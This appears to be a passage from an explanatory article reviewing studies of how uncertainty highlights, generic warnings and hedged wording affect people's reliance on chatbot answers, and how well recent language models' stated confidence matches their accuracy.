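The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and ran fewer searches. Participants may have felt that the scores made checking unnecessary. The groups were right between 62% and 66% of the time, and none of the displays made final answers more accurate.

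The three displays in the experiment differed in where their estimates of doubt came from, as well as in how they showed them. The shading used token probabilities, while the score and the diagram used the model's own statements. The researchers also deliberately kept poor estimates, since current systems produce them, so the result doesn't show that accurate highlights would fail. Together with the car experiment, it suggests that highlights help when they mark a checkable fact, fall mostly on mistakes and leave people with an easy way to find the right answer.

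Highlighting the uncertain passages in an answer may make people too cautious, even when it helps them. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such highlights reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In another experiment, programmers finished faster when the highlights marked code they would probably need to edit.

### Warnings that are the same for every answer

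Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes. Newcomers can learn from it that mistakes happen, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check first. Users also can't tell from it whether to expect 2 or 40 wrong answers in every 100.

A warning could still help by lowering trust that is too high overall. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about language models' limitations reduced excessive trust. But a warning could also lead people to ignore correct advice, as Puppart and Aru's short lesson on ChatGPT did.

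In Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment, everyone who saw AI answers had first read that the system's responses might be inaccurate "even when they sound convincing". When the system was wrong, the group that saw no hedges still answered correctly only 33% of the time, about half the rate of people with no AI. No group saw AI answers without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough to prevent overreliance.

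Warnings inside an answer can be just as uninformative. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the correct reply about the blood-pressure drug gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Both ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional, which is good advice but could not help a reader tell which dose was dangerous.

### How well does stated confidence match accuracy now?

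The wording of 2023 models' answers was a poor guide to their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts. When the models weren't asked to say how certain they were, only about 5% of their answers gave any indication. Across all the prompts, confidently worded answers were wrong 47% of the time and hedged answers 68% of the time. Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong, but the difference was much smaller than in the example above, where the rates were 10% and 50%.

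Newer models do better, though the results depend on the model and the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. The average calibration error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 0.27 for Gemini 3, the second most accurate model. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating, the error was under 0.01, so its highest ratings were reliable on this task.

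*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting, or 0.141 when set to reason less. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model released around the same time, scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. In every model family tested, the larger model of a generation scored better. Being right more often also improves the score, so not all of that advantage comes from better calibration.

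Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports the confidence levels stated by more recent models. In a fairly easy test, each model read values from chart images and answered questions about them, giving 102 scored answers.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
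| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence and accuracy match almost perfectly, but averages can match even when a system is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, as with the system that always says 82%. On a harder test, in which models searched financial documents to answer 41 questions, Sánchez concludes that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. When irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, accuracy fell from nearly 100% on questions that needed two linked facts to between 38% and 71% on those that needed five. If confidence stays the same while accuracy falls this far, the two can match only by coincidence. Sánchez works for a startup, the question set was small, and several conclusions depended on how software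 graded the answers, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

At the limit of a model's abilities, its probability estimates can be poorly calibrated but still help distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometry that it rated as having at least a 50% chance of solving. It solved far fewer than its estimates implied, but it tended to have given higher probabilities to the ones it did solve. A mathematician could not take those percentages at face value, but could use them to decide which problems to try first.

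An ordinary user could treat a chatbot's stated confidence as a rough ranking of its answers. A figure of 60% is a good reason to check an answer, but 98% is a weaker reason to skip checking, especially if the question was hard or the chatbot runs on a small model. Users can also look for contradictions within an answer, even when the chatbot shows no percentage, although correct answers can contain them too.

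### Is a hedge a speaker's admission?

When a friend says "I'm not sure, but I think it's 14 degrees", the hedge lowers the listener's confidence in the figure and limits what the friend has vouched for, so the listener has less to complain about if the figure is wrong. The hedge may also make the friend seem candid, which is a reason to believe the friend's next unhedged statement.

In Kim and colleagues' study, occasional hedging did not seem to make the system's unhedged answers more believable. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the unhedged answers 79.5% of the time, about as often as people who never saw a hedge agreed with the system's answers (80.9%). Participants rated the system's honesty at 3.80 out of 5 without hedges, 3.85 with first-person hedges and 3.90 with impersonal ones. Ratings of how humanlike it seemed also differed little (2.89, 3.02 and 2.99). These results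 are a rough check on whether people take a chatbot's hedge as a candid report. If they did, they should rate the chatbot as more honest and trust its unhedged answers more.

First-person wording did affect how some people explained the doubt. About 21% of those who saw it attributed the hedges to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal wording, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. But people can attribute doubt to an instrument's limits as easily as to a speaker's, so this doesn't show that they saw the system as a speaker. A few participants suspected that the hedges served the company or the system, for example by avoiding responsibility for mistakes or making the system "appear more human".

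Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees sounded more like people judging a speaker. P1 heard a low-confidence label as the makers saying "we want to let you at least know we're trying". P7 expected to be "very mad" if a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. In the experiment, trust fell most when participants learned that an answer marked as highly confident was wrong. But people also lose trust in faulty instruments, so this drop can't show whether participants felt that someone had misled them.

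None of these experiments directly tested whether people take a hedge as a speaker's admission of doubt. A test could give people the same wrong answer with either "I'm about 60% sure" in the text or "Estimated accuracy: 60%" in a box beside it, then reveal the mistake and ask whether anyone owed them an apology. If people take the sentence as an admission, those who read it should feel less wronged than those who saw the box, even if both versions lowered confidence in the answer equally.
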